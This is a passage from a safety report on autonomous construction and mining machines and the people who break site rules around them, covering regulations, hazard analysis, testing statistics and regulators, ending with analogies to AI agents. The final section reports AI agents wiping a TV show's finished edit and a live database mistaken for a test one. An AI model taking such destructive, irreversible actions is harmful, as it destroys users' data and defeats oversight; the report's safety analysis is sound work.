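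The layout also changes faster. Moteki, Yamaguchi and Yuta (2023), in *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察*, a Japanese paper on the safety of construction machinery, point out that conditions differ from site to site and change daily with the weather, so safety has to depend on operators and workers. This is a problem for automation, which removes the operator. A roller driver who sees a surveyor waiting beside the fill can stop and wave them across, but a driverless site needs another way to detect that the surveyor is there.

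### Driverless machines on ordinary jobs

Autonomous machines were working on construction projects in several countries in 2026. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, retrofits excavators to dig without an operator. The excavators are working on infrastructure projects for firms such as Sundt Construction and Zachry Construction (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). On a new runway in Puerto Rico, one operator supervises three autonomous rollers (Raczon, 2026, *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites*). In Switzerland, the building company KIBAG used an autonomous excavator at Tuggen, which MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* describes as that model's first use on a live site.

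Japan has a more useful public record, because its Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) is the client for many of the jobs and publishes how contractors arranged them. MLIT's *自動施工の取組について*, a set of slides on automated construction, counts nine ministry projects with autonomous machines in the 2025 financial year, up from four the year before. Some of the nine were still only planned when MLIT counted them in March 2026.

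On a road project in Okayama, the contractor Fujita used an autonomous roller to compact a stretch of embankment 150 metres long and 35 metres wide. The roller drove at a set speed, made a set number of passes along each lane and changed lanes by itself. Staff checked the satellite positioning before starting it, and could switch it to remote control from a control room that moved along with the work. Fujita kept people away by physically marking out an unmanned area. The dump trucks and the bulldozer still had drivers.

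At a beach in Komatsu, one operator used a remotely controlled excavator to load a tracked dump carrier, then sent the carrier to drive itself to the tipping point and unload. Winter waves can wash over the site, so the main benefit was that the operator could work in a heated room. The work took about one and a half times as long as usual, and the two machines moved only about a tenth of the project's sand. With a single carrier, the operator had little to load while it was away and could in principle watch it, which would be harder with three carriers.

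A third project, on the Monobe River in Kochi, is closer to a mixed site. People drove an excavator at each end of the route, one to load and one to level, and an autonomous carrier moved the soil between them. The carrier had to approach a manned machine twice on every trip.

MLIT's slides report that no particularly serious workplace accidents came to light in the two years of trials, but they don't describe what would have happened at these three sites if somebody had walked in. The accident record is encouraging but weak evidence. Even if each project had a one-in-twenty chance of a serious accident, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in thirteen projects. These projects also separated people from the machines, so the record is little evidence of what happens when somebody crosses the boundary.

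### Japan's safety rules

Before Japan had common rules, each contractor had to explain its precautions to the local labour inspectors and get their agreement, according to MLIT's *建設機械施工の自動化・自律化について*. MLIT's *建設機械の自動施工実施時の労働基準監督署への説明資料項目* lists what three sites told the inspectors. All three had a wireless emergency stop, two had a watcher, and two had machines that stopped if communication failed. None of the three lists includes detecting people.

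The common rules came in March 2024, in MLIT's *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0* (2024). They divide a site into areas:

- In the unmanned area, the autonomous machines work and people stay out.
- The restricted area surrounds it. It must be wide enough to contain a machine that moves unexpectedly, and people normally stay out of it too. A contractor can do without it if a strong fence or the terrain would stop the machine.
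- In the manned area, people work and autonomous machines stay out.
- A relay zone on the boundary lets a manned dump truck come in to load or unload. The driver must stay in the cab, and nobody may enter on foot.

A contractor must tell everyone involved before it moves the boundary, and must cover the automated work and the no-entry areas in training for newcomers. Machines need lights that show their current state, and the rules suggest posting a diagram in break areas to explain what the lights mean. This costs little and makes sense on a site where new people arrive every week.

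Under the rules, a machine that loses contact with its control system must stop, and when contact returns, nobody may release it before checking that the surroundings are safe. This would have covered the truck at Christmas Creek, which reversed into another after its Wi-Fi came back, but not the two trucks that drove off as people were boarding them in December 2019, because those had never lost contact.

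The rules are much less strict about detecting intruders. Monitoring the unmanned area is only "desirable", and contractors need only consider whether a machine should be able to detect people. Some go further. In *建設機械施工の自動化・遠隔化技術の普及による施工のオートメーション化に向けた取組*, Matsuzawa and Nakane report that respondents from four sites that tried out the rules mentioned laser scanners, a system of tags and magnetic fields, and a lidar that stops the machine for a person or an obstacle. After the trials, the ministry added a section on risk assessment by manufacturers, which may lead more of them to fit such sensors.

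This order of priorities makes some sense, because a sensor has nothing to detect if nobody is in the area. MLIT also planned to begin at sites the public can't enter, such as those in the mountains, and to move on to more complex ones later. But the rules depend on the boundary working, though a contractor may substitute other measures that reduce the risk equally. For sites where people and autonomous machines share space, MLIT's slides list the safety rules as a matter for future study.

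### The European Union's machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. It applies to machinery in general, so it should cover mine haul trucks as well as rollers.

Under the regulation, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. Whether it needs both depends on the risk assessment. A manufacturer that relies on enclosure alone could therefore sell a roller that doesn't detect people, but a row of cones around the zone probably wouldn't count as a guard.

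The regulation also provides for a supervisor, who receives information from the machine at a distance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must alert them when a dangerous situation needs their attention, and it must not be able to run if the supervisory function is inactive. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. They may do so only when they can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working.

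Two of these requirements would have mattered in the mining incidents. A controller hundreds of kilometres away would have needed a view of the ground around a truck before restarting it. The machine's control system must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has given it an order. That seems to rule out what happened at Jimblebar, where staff cleared trucks to drive past real obstacles. The regulation might not prevent an automatic restart, because the duty to see the area applies to the supervisor's actions.

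The manufacturer's instructions must specify the characteristics of the machine's travel areas, working areas and danger zones. A manufacturer can describe the kind of ground a roller is suited to, but it can't know that a subcontractor will put a tool store on the wrong side of an embankment, so someone on the construction site has to deal with changes like that.

Many person-detecting cameras rely on machine learning, and the rules for them are unfinished. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the machinery law. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add these requirements to the machinery law. Until then, the general safety requirements still apply, but manufacturers have no harmonised standard under that law for showing that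 such a camera is good enough.

### The position in the United States

American workplace law has no equivalent. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has seven sections of construction rules on vehicles, machinery and marine work, and none of their titles refers to autonomous machines.

*Material handling equipment* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to bulldozers, loaders, graders and similar earthmoving equipment but leaves specific rules for compactors until later, a gap that affects even ordinary rollers.

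The main rule that remains is the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to protect their workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA has long considered the clause alongside its specific rules, as it did in its reply to a labourers' safety fund that had sent in statistics on deaths in road construction (OSHA, 1998). The clause is broad enough to cover a driverless roller, and the mining record would make it hard for a contractor to argue that nobody recognised the hazard. But the clause doesn't specify whether the contractor should put up a fence, fit a sensor or employ a watcher, and a dispute about that may arise only after somebody is hurt.

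California took a blunter approach to farm machinery, requiring self-propelled equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" (Deffebach, 2020, *Cal-OSHA Regulatory Landscape*). An operator on board can notice a person in the way, but requiring one removes most of the reason to buy a driverless tractor.

### What researchers have measured

Few studies have examined how construction workers behave near heavy autonomous machines. The closest is the factory experiment by Howey and colleagues, in which workers squeezed a handheld trigger to show how threatened they felt as a large automated vehicle passed. When they could set the vehicle's path, they again preferred a distance of 1.5 to 2 metres. As the example below shows, a roller moving at walking pace may need slightly more than that to stop. So a worker could feel comfortable beside a roller and still be too close for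 it to stop in time if it turned towards them.

*Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry* (2021), a review of research on building and construction, describes a study in which people did a construction task with a simulated robot in virtual reality. They felt safer when they and the robot had separate work areas, and the separation helped them gradually come to trust the robot. This helps contractors, because workers seem to like the arrangement that protects them best. But workers who come to trust a machine while separated from it may also be more willing to enter its work area.

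Most construction studies have treated trust as fixed, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025). That study instead tracked how trust changed among 30 participants who used a mobile robot to deliver materials and gather information. Change over time matters on a building site, where somebody on their first day may work next to a person who has watched the same roller turn round safely many times. But the study's participants were working with the robot, whereas a plasterer who walks past a roller shares no task with it and may hardly think about it.

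*EdgeAI Drone for Autonomous Construction Site Demonstrator* (2025) describes a field test of a system for routing machines around people who wander into the area. The test site in Gebze, Turkey, measured 50 by 100 metres and had an autonomous excavator and a driverless ground vehicle. A drone flew over the site and reported the positions of the people it detected, and a control station changed the machines' routes in response. From above, a drone can detect someone behind a heap of soil whom a sensor on the machine can't. But the two machines travelled only about 250 metres in total, and the detection models fell short of real-time requirements. The site also had full lidar coverage, Wi-Fi and 5G, which few contractors could install for a three-week job.

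Published tests of how well autonomous construction machines detect crouching or partly hidden workers are hard to find. This gap is serious because construction workers spend much of the day kneeling, bending or standing behind materials. As with pedestrian detection in mines, nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know the error rates.

### Two minutes across the compactor's area

Suppose a worker wants to cross an embankment where a driverless roller is compacting an area the size of the one in Okayama. The walk from the middle of one long side to the middle of the other is 35 metres straight across, or 185 metres round the end. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the short cut saves 107 seconds. In the crossing model for mines, a driver saved only ten seconds, so the temptation to cut across is much greater here.

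The short cut will nearly always end without injury. If the roller is two metres wide and travels at 5 km/h, a person walking steadily is out of its lane in about a second and a half, during which it moves two metres. But the worker might drop a phone and bend down for it, or pass close behind the roller just before it reverses. Even at walking pace, the roller can crush somebody.

The barrier is the first protection the worker reaches. It will stop somebody who is lost, but this worker knows the way and can step over it. In a mine, the distances are longer and the same person would probably be in a pickup, which a bank of earth stops much better than it stops a pedestrian.

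The worker should have learned in training to keep out of the roller's area. But if the contractor moved the boundary on Monday while the worker was at another site, they may believe the area is further along. Mines have this problem too, though their staff usually have longer to learn the layout, and many have a site awareness screen.

The worker on the embankment has no screen, and the roller probably has no information about the worker's position. A mine's avoidance boundaries would protect a pickup but not a person on foot. The construction site could do better than the mine if it used tags like those in the Japanese trials. The tags would protect regular staff who remembered to wear them, but not a delivery driver or a teenager who had climbed the fence.

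That leaves the machine's own sensors and anyone watching. The table uses the stopping formula from the section on braking, assuming level ground and an illustrative deceleration of 1 m/s². It allows one second between detection and braking, and three more for a person to notice the worker and press a stop button.

| Who or what triggers the stop | Roller at 5 km/h | Haul truck at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
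| A sensor on the machine | 2.4 m | 73 m |
| A person with a stop button | 6.5 m | 106 m |

Detection is much easier for the roller's sensor than for the haul truck's, because it has to detect a person a few metres away, who fills much of its view, rather than one at the far end of a football pitch. It must work equally well in both directions, because a roller spends about half its time reversing. A touch-sensitive bumper, one of the measures that *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) lists for robots on construction sites, would not be enough, because it reacts only on contact and, on these figures, the roller would travel another 2.4 metres before stopping.

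A watcher can also be effective at this speed. If the restricted area is ten metres wide, the worker takes about seven seconds to cross it, which is long enough for an attentive person to stop the roller before the worker reaches the unmanned area. But somebody who supervises three rollers, as in Puerto Rico, and spends ten seconds on each can leave one unwatched for up to 20 seconds, and the worker needs only 25 to cross the whole unmanned area. A mine controller with 25 trucks would have even less chance of noticing.

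If a roller stops for a worker who then bends down below the sensor's view, the path may seem clear, and a roller that restarts by itself would drive forward. Haul trucks in exception mode restart this way. The Japanese rules require a check after a lost connection but not after a stop triggered by a sensor. A roller that has detected a person should stay where it is until somebody has looked and released it. This would be a burden for a mine with hundreds of brief stops a day, but a contractor with one roller could easily manage it.

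The supervisor should then ask why the worker needed to cross. Pausing the roller while somebody walks 35 metres takes 25 seconds, or perhaps a minute with a radio call and a check afterwards. The detour takes the worker longer than that, so the site would lose less time by letting people ask for a pause. If ten people an hour wanted to cross, the pauses would take up a sixth of the roller's time, and it would be better to move whatever they were walking to.

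## How safe behaviour around rule-breakers is verified

A roller that stops for one worker may not stop for the next, who might be kneeling or half hidden behind a heap of soil. A contractor can't wait for people to walk in front of the roller to find out how often it fails, so evidence that it is safe has to come from analysing the design, from tests that put nobody in danger and from the operating record. That evidence is weakest for people who do something the designers didn't expect.

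### Finding hazards on paper

Hazard analysis comes first, because testers tend to test only for hazards somebody has already thought of. In 2021, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four methods in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. The mining company Maules Creek Coal had to provide for the study under a legal undertaking after an incident in April 2018, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *New report explores automation risk in mining*.

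- In preliminary hazard analysis, a group lists unwanted events and then discusses their causes and consequences.
- In failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the group takes one component at a time and lists the ways in which it could fail to do its job.
- In strategies analysis for enhancing resilience (SAfER), the group considers what information people need and the different ways they might act, such as guessing, copying a colleague or following the procedure.
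- In system theoretic process analysis (STPA), the group draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It then considers when each command could be unsafe, even with every part working.

The researchers, mostly from the University of Queensland, held three one-day workshops, on autonomous haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and remotely controlled processing plants. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each. The agenda allowed 75 minutes per method. The table gives one finding about haul trucks from each method and the average scores out of five that participants gave that method.

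| Method | A finding about haul trucks | Ease of learning | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hazard analysis | After recovering from an exception, a truck usually moves some distance before it recognises obstacles again | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | A worker may not lock an area because somebody else has already locked it | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | Drivers may park in a truck's path because they expect it to stop | 3.50 | 3.96 |
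| STPA | An excavator may move after its driver has created a loading bay, before the truck arrives | 3.25 | 3.83 |

The findings are more useful than the scores. If a truck briefly can't recognise obstacles when it restarts, its sensors can't protect someone standing right in front of it. A worker who relies on a colleague's lock may lose all protection when the colleague releases it and leaves.

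SAfER produced the most findings about rule-breaking. Participants said light-vehicle drivers learn to take corners so as to avoid the trucks' permission lines, so that no truck stops and needs recovering. The group thought the design should encourage this. It also noted that drivers may assume a truck will follow the existing wheel tracks, which is dangerous if the control system has changed the route.

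The scores are weak evidence for choosing a method. The researchers have no scores from after participants tried the methods in the haul truck workshop, so the averages come from about nine people in the other two workshops. The methods rated most and least effective differ by only 0.26 points, and participants agreed least about SAfER, which scored highest. No participants had formal training in SAfER or STPA, while about half had training in each of the other two methods. In a shorter account of the study, *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues (2022) conclude that no method was significantly more effective than the others, and suggest combining them.

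The scores also measure what participants thought of a method, not how many hazards it helped them find. A stronger experiment would give separate groups the same design with several known hazards and count how many each group found.

### Incidents in which nothing broke

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) suits component failures, such as a brake valve sticking or a sensor losing power. Participants found it harder to apply to interactions between people and machines. The near miss of December 2019, when two trucks drove off as people were boarding them, helps to explain why.

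An analyst using FMECA could list several ways an avoidance boundary could fail, such as being missing, too small, in the wrong place or still there after the vehicle has gone. None of these happened in 2019, because the boundary disappeared as designed once staff had deactivated the vehicle. A list of failures would probably leave out a boundary that disappears at the right time while somebody is standing beside a truck.

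Preliminary hazard analysis can include such a case if someone in the group thinks of it. The haul truck group listed a truck that moves off as a person approaches, and gave recovery from an exception as one cause. But the workshop took place 17 months after the near miss, so some participants may have known about it. Participants said the method relies on past experience, which is a weakness when the system is new.

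With STPA, the group can find the problem without having heard of the incident. The hazard here is a truck moving while someone on foot is close enough to be hit. The command to examine is "resume", which lets a truck drive on after a temporary stop. The left-hand column below uses the workshops' headings.

| Problem with the "resume" command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The truck never receives it | The truck blocks the road, and somebody walks up to recover it |
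| It comes when it shouldn't | The truck moves with a person on its ladder |
| It comes too early | The truck moves before the recovery crew has left |
| It comes too late | The crew decides that the truck is stranded and approaches it |
| It comes in the wrong order | The truck moves before its horn has sounded |

The analysts then look for how each of these could happen. The command could come while a person is on the ladder because the control system has positions for vehicles but not for people on foot. It could come late because a boundary around a silent vehicle held the truck for a long time. Together these causes describe the 2019 near miss fairly well, and neither requires a broken part.

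The same exercise applies to "deactivate", the command that staff used on the nearby vehicles. Deactivating a vehicle is unsafe whenever a truck is waiting for that vehicle's boundary to disappear. A designer who noticed this could make the screen list every truck the command would release and ask the controller to confirm that nobody is near them.

STPA still depends on the group choosing the right commands to analyse. The published table for haul trucks covers creating a loading bay and suspending a truck, but not an automatic restart. It also includes two unrelated rows about filling a tanker.

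### Reliable braking and unreliable recognition

Once designers know the hazards, they set a required reliability level for each safety function, such as braking on command. The level depends on how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way.

ISO 13849, which covers machinery in general, has performance levels from a to e. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the two scales correspond roughly as follows.

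| Average time between dangerous failures | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 hours | a | none |
| 100,000 to 330,000 hours | b | SIL 1 |
| 330,000 to 1 million hours | c | SIL 1 |
| 1 million to 10 million hours | d | SIL 2 |
| 10 million to 100 million hours | e | SIL 3 |

SIL 4 requires failures to be even rarer. ISO 19014 adapts the approach to earth-moving machinery, with machine performance levels also running from a to e.

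These levels are demanding. Fifty trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year run a combined 300,000 hours a year. At performance level d, a given safety function would fail dangerously somewhere in that fleet once every 3 to 33 years on average.

But a high level for the brake command covers only what happens after the software decides to brake. Suppose the command fails once in 100,000 uses, and the sensors miss a kneeling person once in 100 approaches. In 100,000 approaches, the truck fails to brake about 1,001 times. If engineers make the command ten times as reliable, the number falls to about 1,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from failures to recognise the person, which certification of the braking system doesn't measure.

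*System Safety for Autonomous Mining*, a 2021 white paper from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, states that functional safety does not adequately cover systems that depend on human behaviour or interact with people. It raises the same concern about machine learning and complex sensor processing, and warns that a mine may be unable to rely on such software for a significant reduction in risk. In that case, the mine needs protection that doesn't depend on the software, such as a physical barrier.

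The white paper also refers to two standards intended to fill the gap. ISO 21448, for road vehicles, deals with functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. UL 4600 covers the safety evaluation of autonomous products, including those that use machine learning. Neither removes the need to find out how often a particular truck fails to detect a particular kind of intruder.

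### Staging an intrusion

Before a fleet starts work, the mine and its suppliers carry out commissioning tests. Under the 2015 code from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, these should cover the safety systems, the machines' operating performance and how well the systems work together. Testers should use a suitable area, such as a segregated one, and record defects as well as passes. They should also be able to trace each result to the system version they tested. Mines should base the test plan on the supplier's recommended procedures, but the code sets no minimum number of trials.

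Testers have to stage an intrusion to see how an autonomous truck responds to a rule-breaker. They could pull a soft dummy across the road on a sledge, or send a remotely controlled pickup through a give-way sign. They would record when the truck detected the intruder, when its brakes took effect and how much road was left when it stopped. They could then repeat the test with the truck loaded or reversing, on a wet slope, in dust or at night.

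The number of trials matters a great deal. Suppose the truck fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a large number of trials the solution is close to

p = 3/n

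Thirty trials take perhaps a day, and if the truck completes them all without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 500 hours of testing at ten minutes each. If the truck fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

Even a good truck could easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 10,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The supplier would be tempted to call that failure a fluke, so the testers should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and what happens after one.

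The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers pull the same dummy across the same spot 3,000 times, the software will probably respond in much the same way each time, and the last 2,900 trials will add little evidence. If they instead divide the trials equally among ten combinations of weather, load and posture, each combination gets only 300, and the bound for any one of them, with no failures, is about one in 100.

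Real intrusions may differ from all those staged in tests. Testers usually start with clean sensors and a truck in good condition. A dummy may reflect laser light differently from a person in a dusty jacket. The safety driver or observer knows that an intrusion is coming, and the test designers can only include behaviour they have thought of.

A more serious problem is that the conditions that cause people to make mistakes can also make those people harder to detect. In thick dust, a pickup driver is more likely to miss a turn, and an autonomous truck is less likely to detect the pickup. Suppose a truck stops for everyone in clear air but fails to stop for half the intruders in thick dust. It would pass 3,000 trials on clear days. If one real intrusion in 50 happens in thick dust, the truck fails in one intrusion out of 100, ten times the rate the trials seemed to rule out.

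Incident reports and SAfER workshops can help testers choose more realistic intrusions, such as a person at the boarding ladder, a water cart that turns late, or a visitor whose escort vehicle has broken down. These tests would still miss behaviour that nobody has seen yet, but they would be much better than having someone walk towards the front of a parked truck in daylight.

### What a clean record can show

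The same arithmetic applies to operating hours. If a fleet runs for T hours without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/T per hour, assuming deaths occur independently and at a constant rate.

For the fleet of 50 trucks, one year without a death gives an upper bound of one death per 100,000 hours, which would mean three deaths a year in that fleet. Any record with no events has this limitation, because it cannot rule out a rate at which about three would be expected over the same period.

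The Western Australian code sets a harder target, calling for controls that make an autonomous operation at least as safe as could reasonably be expected from a conventional one. If conventional trucks were involved in one death per 10 million hours (a made-up figure), the fleet would have to run for 30 million hours, or 100 years, without a death to show that it was no worse.

Pooling records from many mines is faster. If all 5,684 trucks in GlobalData's 2026 count ran autonomously for 6,000 hours a year, they would pass 30 million hours in less than eleven months. But the pooled figure would be only as reliable as the reporting, and it would combine records from different manufacturers, software versions and site rules.

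As with the company incident rates, crossings would be a better basis than hours for judging how safely a truck behaves around rule-breakers, so a mine that wants a better estimate needs to count them. If 20 drivers cut in front of the fleet's trucks in a year and none was hit, the upper bound on the chance of a collision is about 14% per crossing.

### Simulation and replay

Engineers can simulate thousands of intrusions overnight and vary one thing at a time, such as when a pickup pulls out. Simulation is probably the only practical way to cover many combinations of speed, slope and visibility.

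A million successful runs put a very tight bound on the simulated truck's failure rate, but the real truck may fail more often. Engineers should therefore stage some of the same intrusions with a real truck and compare its detection and stopping distances with those in the simulation. They can trust the simulation more in conditions close to those they have checked.

Simulation can also test people. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends "human-in-the-loop" simulation, in which real operators respond to a simulated system. A mine could use it to check whether controllers restart the wrong truck when several have stopped at once, a mistake that came up in the haul truck workshop.

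Engineers replay the sensor data from a real near miss through a new version of the software and check whether it detects the vehicle sooner. This means they do not have to invent the driver's behaviour. Jimblebar's 135 recorded possible collisions could be useful test cases, if the mine kept the sensor data.

A replay becomes less reliable once the new software does something different from the recording. If it braked two seconds earlier, the truck would be further back, its sensors would record a different view, and the pickup driver might respond differently. Engineers can simulate the rest of the encounter, but they have to assume what the driver would have done.

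The saved events are also biased toward what the truck detected. When a truck brakes for a pickup, the event is easy to find in the log, but if it passes a kneeling mechanic without detecting them and nobody is hurt, nothing flags the recording for review. A mine could look for missed detections by having people review random stretches of ordinary driving, especially near workshops and loading areas. It could also look for missed vehicles by comparing the truck's detections with the positions that vehicles broadcast.

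### After the software or the map changes

Test results apply to the system as tested. A new version of the detection software may recognise pickup trucks better but kneeling people worse, so 3,000 successful trials with the old version can't simply count as evidence for the new one.

The Western Australian code recommends that any change to the design or settings be approved in advance, logged, and followed by a review and acceptance tests. It also recommends controls to prevent unauthorised changes. The Global Mining Guidelines Group also recommends a procedure for returning to the previous version, and new tests at each site after a significant software change. Testing at each site makes sense because software that works at a dry mine may work poorly at a wet one.

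Repeating every trial after every update would be impractical. A reasonable approach is to run a fixed set of simulated and replayed intrusions each time, then stage a smaller number with a real truck. The set should include every case that an earlier version got wrong. Engineers also need to change some cases from time to time, or they may improve the software only for the tests.

Maps change more often than software, and a map change can create a hazard without affecting the truck's sensors. An unmarked turning loop did this at Jimblebar in 2014. Before a new lane opens, somebody could drive it in a light vehicle to check the signs and sight lines, and confirm that the people working nearby know about it.

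Training has to keep up with changes to the system too. Participants in the haul truck workshop warned that it can lag behind, so a controller may not know what an override now does. They also worried that changes to intersections and rules could cause problems for drivers of manned vehicles.

Expanding the use of the machines is a change too, even if the software stays the same. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) warns mines against doing this without new risk management. Wilpinjong made this mistake when it added dozers. People's behaviour can also change without any update to the machines, so a mine should keep counting crossings long after commissioning.

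### Safety cases, audits and the place of people

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The Global Mining Guidelines Group wants it to cover how people interact with the system, both in normal operation and when part of the system isn't working. It should also confirm the assumptions behind the analysis and explain how the site controls any unresolved risks.

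This could be a good way to deal with rule-breaking if the assumptions are specific. Assuming that "drivers will follow the give-way rule" is almost useless, because everyone knows that some won't. A mine can use its replays to check a more specific assumption, such as "fewer than five vehicles a month will fail to give way at this intersection". If the count reaches 20, the safety argument no longer holds and the mine has to change something.

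An independent auditor can check whether anyone is doing this. The Western Australian code says that a site's validation process may include independent auditing, partly to confirm that the site has acted on earlier recommendations and responded properly to incidents. But an auditor who only compares the system with its specification won't notice a hazard that the specification leaves out. Letting the auditor choose some of the staged intrusions and pick recordings at random would be more useful.

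Critics are partly right that safety standards neglect people. The white paper advises mines to confirm that they are using equipment as intended before treating compliance with standards as sufficient. Rule-breaking falls outside intended use, so compliance alone is least adequate when people break the rules, which is also when they most need protection.

The standards do take some account of people. ISO 12100 requires designers to consider foreseeable misuse, and ISO 17757 has some content on training. Under the New South Wales guideline, mines should also consider pedestrians "whether authorised to be in a work area or not", along with people in vehicles and on structures. But designers get numerical targets for the reliability of a brake circuit and no comparable target for how often a truck may fail to detect a person who shouldn't be there.

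The white paper proposes human-systems integration, which means considering people at every stage of design and operation. It covers staffing, personnel selection, training, the design of equipment around human abilities, safety analysis and occupational health. This is sensible, but it is mostly a list of things to consider. The project leaders came from BHP and Rio Tinto, and manufacturers such as Caterpillar and Komatsu took part. They know the machines well, but they have an interest in keeping the requirements flexible. The group describes the paper as educational and did not put it through the review and vote required for a guideline.

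### What regulators check

Under the 2015 code, a company planning a new autonomous mine in Western Australia had to submit a project management plan to the regulator, and a company automating an existing mine was supposed to submit an addendum. The plan covered the system's limitations, the tasks people would do inside the autonomous area, commissioning, test protocols and ways of investigating failures. A regulator reading such a plan can notice a missing topic much more easily than a wrong assumption, such as that people will always look at the mode lights.

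New laws replaced the safety parts of that regime on 31 March 2022, but older guidance is still valid, according to *Codes of practice*, a page from the state's mining department, DEMIRS. Mines now need a safety management system, which *New Western Australia work health and safety WHS laws commence*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes as only vaguely comparable to the old plans. The operator must have the system in place before mining begins, according to Safety Solutions' *WA launches Mine Safety Management System code of practice* (2022). It must include a plan for managing the hazards of roads and other areas where mobile machinery operates, according to myosh's *WorkSafe mine safety review*.

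Western Australian mines must also include reportable incidents in a quarterly report. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incident in mining* describes these as unplanned events that cause injury, ill health, damage or loss, or could have done so. A pickup that cuts in front of a haul truck would seem to fit this description even if the truck stops in time, though the regulations set out the details. The reports can't include crossings that nobody noticed.

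New South Wales relies more on the mine's own judgement. Burns (2022), in *Regulatory considerations for automation*, explains that the state's regulator neither approves autonomous equipment nor requires mines to give notice before introducing it. The regulator can prohibit the equipment over concerns about a serious risk to workers, and can order a mine to correct a breach. Mines must report incidents that include collisions, loss of control of a large autonomous machine, and a machine moving unintentionally or failing to stop.

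The regulator also runs planned assessments. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) sets out a programme on collisions involving equipment in autonomous mode, with five critical controls:

- the layout and construction of the areas where vehicles operate
- the separation of people from vehicles and equipment
- proximity detection and collision avoidance
- autonomous systems that are fit for purpose
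- isolating machines from their energy sources, releasing any stored energy and verifying that this has worked

The NSW Resources Regulator defines a critical control as one that by itself materially affects how likely or how serious an event is. Inspectors check the documents for each control and how the mine applies it on site, and can issue compliance notices. The list of controls rightly relies little on drivers remembering to give way, but it has no separate item for in-cab screens or mode lights, which contributed to several of the Western Australian incidents.

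The NSW Resources Regulator says it publishes a summary at the end of each programme, but no results from this one seem to be public. Its *Metalliferous assessment reports*, which lists findings at metal mines up to August 2026, includes nothing on autonomous equipment.

An earlier programme covered proximity and collision avoidance technology at 29 surface coal sites in late 2021. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Proximity awareness and collision avoidance* (2022) reports that the mines had identified the collision hazard and introduced a wide range of controls, including right-of-way rules based on a hierarchy of vehicles instead of the state's road rules. The conflict with drivers' road habits therefore also arises outside Western Australia.

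Since 20 March 2026, mines in New South Wales have had to complete an extra structured report after every reportable vehicle interaction, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Roads or other vehicle operating areas ancillary reporting requirements*. These reports are meant to show where and how controls fail. If they also record what the driver saw and intended, they could provide the information about slips and deliberate violations that is missing from the Western Australian summaries.

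## What carries over to general AI agents

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that uses software tools to act on a person's behalf. It might tidy a shared drive, move meetings or change the code behind a website. Like a haul truck, it works among people who forget, misread and ignore things, so most of a mine's protections have a rough equivalent in an office. The match is imperfect, mainly because people can influence an agent by what they tell it, and could persuade it to skip a precaution in a way they can't with a truck.

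### Who breaks the rules around an agent

An agent takes instructions from its user, works on files that belong to the user's colleagues, and reads emails and web pages from strangers. Any of these people can go wrong in the ways drivers do. A user may slip and type "old reports" instead of "old drafts". A manager may order the deletion of a folder because they wrongly believe somebody has copied it. A contractor may knowingly ask for salary data they have no right to see. Instructions can also conflict without anyone breaking a rule, for instance if one person wants a folder deleted by Friday and another is still using it.

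An autonomous haul truck can brake when someone breaks the rules and gets in its way. With a general AI agent, the person breaking the rules is often the one giving the instructions, so giving way to them would mean doing the wrong thing sooner. The closest equivalent of braking is to hold off on the action and ask. Like the truck, the agent can do this without first working out whether the person is careless or dishonest, and someone who made a mistake will usually correct it at once.

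### Limited access

Mines protect people most reliably by keeping them and the machines apart. For an agent, the equivalent is access to only the files, accounts and websites that the task requires. News reports suggest that some people give agents far more access than that. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only some of the data.

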